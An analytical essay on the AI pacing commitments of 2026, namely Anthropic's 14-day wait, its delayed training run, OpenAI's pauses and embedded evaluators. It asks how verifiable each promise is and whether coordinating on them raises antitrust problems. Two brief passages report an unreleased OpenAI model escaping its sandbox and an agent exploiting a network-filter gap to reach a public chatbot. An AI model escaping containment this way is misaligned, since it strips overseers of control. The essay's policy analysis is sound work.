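In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. It switched to more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In June the company argued for having the option of a joint pause. It reasoned that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

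In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down, so a signatory could keep training models without breaking any commitment.

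OpenAI stopped some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. By 11 September, Altman had spoken at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

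The next day, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within hours.

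On 20 September an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and reached a public chatbot. Five days later, the company announced that it had paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its newest generation of models, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Customers could still use ChatGPT. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI also held back the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

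The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, when AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It was the closest the companies came to a joint commitment. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of evaluators. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published another text.

These promises and proposals differ in how easily anyone could show that a company had broken them:

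| Date | Promise or proposal | Made by | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Request for tools to pace AI development | Employees, jointly | Nothing |
| 12 September | "Employee-like access" for outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI, separately | Admitting no evaluators |
| 25 September | No training of the newest models without further safeguards | OpenAI alone | Resuming with no new safeguards |
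| 29 September | Steps such as admitting evaluators | Companies, with the White House | Refusing all outside assessment |
| 30 November | 14-day wait before a new frontier model does capability research | Anthropic alone | Giving it such work on the second day |
| 30 November | No pre-training of the next model before January | Anthropic alone | Starting the main run in December |
| 30 November | "Evolving limits" on superintelligence | OpenAI, as a proposal for all developers | Nothing, until someone sets a limit |

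### What counts as employee-like access

Amodei's September plan relies on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, much as some bank supervisors do. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

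Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase and said this fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

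The same agreements can therefore satisfy one of OpenAI's promises and fall short of another. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it is too early to call this a broken promise. But "employee-like" access would be hard to enforce even after the last phase, because employees' access varies so much. An engineer who runs the training clusters can see which model did which job, while someone in sales probably cannot. A company could give evaluators the access of a typical employee and still withhold everything they needed to see. A better promise would list the records that evaluators may read and the staff they may interview.

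Outside groups quickly proposed details. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared with more than 100 signatures. Under its conditions, a company could not own its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they found. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating problems. It suggests starting with how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

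Those are sensible safety priorities, but none of them is the speed of development, so an evaluator could examine all three without noticing that a company had broken a promise about pace. Quarterly reports would also be a slow way to check a 14-day wait. If a company broke the wait just after one report, the public might not find out for three months.

### When the 14 days begin

Anthropic's most precise promise is that for the "first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of ...", it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the full passage, in which Amodei calls the wait an experiment. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately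 improving the next one and gives people more time to study it.

The words "after training" leave unclear when the 14 days start, because developers train a model in stages. Suppose pre-training ends on 1 March and post-training on 12 April. If the wait starts in March, it ends on 15 March, before the model is finished, and barely delays the company. If it starts in April, it ends on 26 April, but unfinished versions of the model might have been doing research for six weeks before it starts.

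annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a more precise starting point. Whenever a developer wanted to use a version of a model internally, it would first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of that version's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period was over. The period might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could not swap in a different version, because the fingerprint would not match, and it could not backdate the start.

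This rule would delay researchers' access to new models but not prevent it. If a developer filed a new version every week, under a 14-day wait its researchers would still get one every week, each two weeks old. The developer could also keep training a version while it waited. The post considers blocking this training but rejects the idea, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

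Anthropic's promise applies only to models that advance "the frontier", and Amodei's wording leaves unclear whether that means Anthropic's own best model, the best on sale or the best anywhere. A new model that was no more capable than the last but ten times cheaper to run could greatly speed up research without triggering the wait. The hash proposal would cover a model family once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. "Substantially" is also vague, but a developer could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because the baseline stays the same until another model completes a wait.

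### What counts as capability research

Because of the word "aimed", whether Anthropic keeps its promise depends on what it intends. If a new model spends its first week looking for security flaws and happens to discover a faster training method, the company has kept its promise. Anthropic could also have the model write practice tasks or training text for its successor and argue that this was production, not research. Those outputs might improve the next model more than a week of experiments would.

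Häggström also quotes the rule Amodei proposes for legislation. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". This would cover the practice tasks, since the rule is not limited to research. But Amodei calls some long-standing uses of AI mundane, such as writing code to filter training data, and wants to draw the line somewhere between these and full self-improvement. Better filtering makes better models, so the rule, read strictly, would forbid work that Amodei apparently wants to allow.

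A list of prohibited jobs would be clearer than either wording. For example, the company could bar a new model from working on pre-training code, designing experiments or producing training data, but let it work on security and customer service. Evaluators could then compare the list with the company's records of which model did what. The 14-day promise does not name anyone to do this, though Amodei included checking commitments among the tasks he gave embedded evaluators in September. Under the proposed law, a qualified agency could also lengthen the wait substantially.

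Lifland estimates that if developers applied a wait of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's wait would probably achieve less because it covers only models that advance the frontier. Lifland still considers Anthropic's wait worth having, partly as practice. The AI Futures Project's version of the rule sets a minimum age of nine months.

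Häggström's estimate is more generous to Anthropic, but the verdict is harsher. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, and if no other progress happens during the waits. Häggström finds this almost indescribably inadequate. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would gain 360 to 540 days. Lifland's figures are lower because they account for research that continues during the waits.

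### The delayed training run

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

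Research and development continued during the six weeks, so the company could use the time to prepare. Suppose the run would have taken 100 days. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, six weeks of research shorten the run to about 90 days and recover 10 of the 42 days lost. At the rumoured rate of tenfold a year, they shorten it to 77 days and recover 23. In Lifland's model, the total delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

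None of this preparation would break Anthropic's promise, which covers only the date of one run. Even that date could be disputed, because developers usually test a recipe on smaller models first, and a large enough test looks much like the start of the real run.

OpenAI's September condition is looser because the company decides for itself whether it is confident. It had already added blocks at two layers of its defences after the escape, so it could arguably have resumed training at once, but it decided not to restart the run in which the escape had happened. An outsider could verify that OpenAI had abandoned one run and started another, but not whether its managers were confident.

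### Did Anthropic's faster progress break a promise?

In November, two months after Amodei called for slower progress, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This might seem to show that Anthropic was defecting from its own campaign.

Amodei had already acknowledged the trend in September, writing that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and that this was happening at Anthropic too. This speedup was the first of two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down. With the 14-day wait, announced after METR published its finding, Anthropic is trying to weaken the same process.

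Anthropic kept to the wording of its promises, because it had not promised any particular speed. Amodei's sentence "We must slow the pace" describes an aim for the whole industry and sets neither a date nor a rate. Faster progress plainly fails that aim, but the failure may not be deliberate. If a company's pace would have risen to 2.2 times its old level without any restraint and instead rose to 2.0 times, the company is 9 percent below its unrestrained pace but still moving twice as fast as before. Nobody outside the company could have known what its unrestrained pace would have been.

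A promise about speed would need a baseline and a measure that both sides accepted in advance, such as a maximum gain on a fixed set of tests each quarter. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times its earlier pace, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times would have been too wide to show whether it had kept that promise. But the public has an estimate because METR could study the company and publish the result, which is some evidence that outside evaluators can be useful.

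### Weak or self-serving

Trent argues that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that it protects the companies already in front. Jeremy Howard, who opposes slowing AI down, made a version of this complaint in June, before Amodei's first essay. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should bar itself from using that model. Anthropic was instead using its top model for frontier research.

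The 14-day wait applies Howard's principle for two weeks at a time. Holding back public releases, which both Anthropic and OpenAI did that autumn, does not answer the objection, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, a more relevant sacrifice. The delays have commercial costs, so they are poor evidence of pure self-interest. But a company in the lead risks less with a short delay than with a long one. If Anthropic were a month ahead of its rivals, a 14-day wait would preserve its lead and a 60-day wait would probably lose it.

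Häggström thinks this should not matter, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably reply that Anthropic improves the whole industry by competing at the front, where rivals copy its safety practices to win recruits and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate", and points out that a safety-minded company in the lead also makes others race faster towards superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts. A longer wait would be well worth it if one company's restraint also slowed its rivals, but nobody has measured whether restraint has that effect.

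OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, is easier to criticise because it commits the company to so little. It calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had just published its pre-training losses, which could supply the missing numbers, but no model can exceed the limit until developers agree on what those numbers are.

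Reece observes that Amodei is mostly concerned with how fast AI advances and OpenAI with how far it gets ahead of people. A company could therefore meet one standard while ignoring the other, either by observing every waiting period and still building something far beyond human understanding, or by racing to an agreed ceiling and stopping there. If each company adopted only its own standard, each could honestly accuse the other of defecting.

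### The antitrust problem

A shared standard would prevent such disputes, but competitors who write one together may be breaking the law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An antitrust suit over the slowdown followed the same month.

US antitrust law allows companies to watch each other and act alike, as long as they have not agreed to do so. But courts can infer an agreement from very little evidence. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1939, a cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and demanding minimum ticket prices for their films. The Court held that the distributors joined a conspiracy when they followed the plan, knowing that the others had been invited too. When an essay calls for joint limits and rivals publicly agree within hours,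 the sequence uncomfortably resembles that case.

The resemblance is weaker for evaluators, because admitting them does not reduce what a company produces. It would be much stronger if Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted a 14-day wait. To make cheating easy to recognise, they would want to count the 14 days from the same point, use the same list of prohibited research, have the same auditor and notify each other of violations. A plaintiff could cite each of these details. Vague and slightly different promises would be safer in court, but nobody could say when a company had broken one. The nuclear powers' unwritten moratorium had the same weakness, though for other reasons.

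Support from the White House does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, holding that a price-fixing scheme was not lawful just because officials knew of it and tolerated it. Congress could grant an exemption or, as Amodei proposes, put the waiting period into law. OpenAI's proposal needs that protection even more because it would have developers agree on how smart their systems may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

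Until there is such a law, a company can define its own promises precisely. Anthropic could, at little legal risk, publish when its 14 days start, what work is prohibited and who the auditor is. Offering to wait longer on condition that OpenAI did the same would be riskier, and according to Häggström, that is Amodei's condition for accepting 60 to 90 days.
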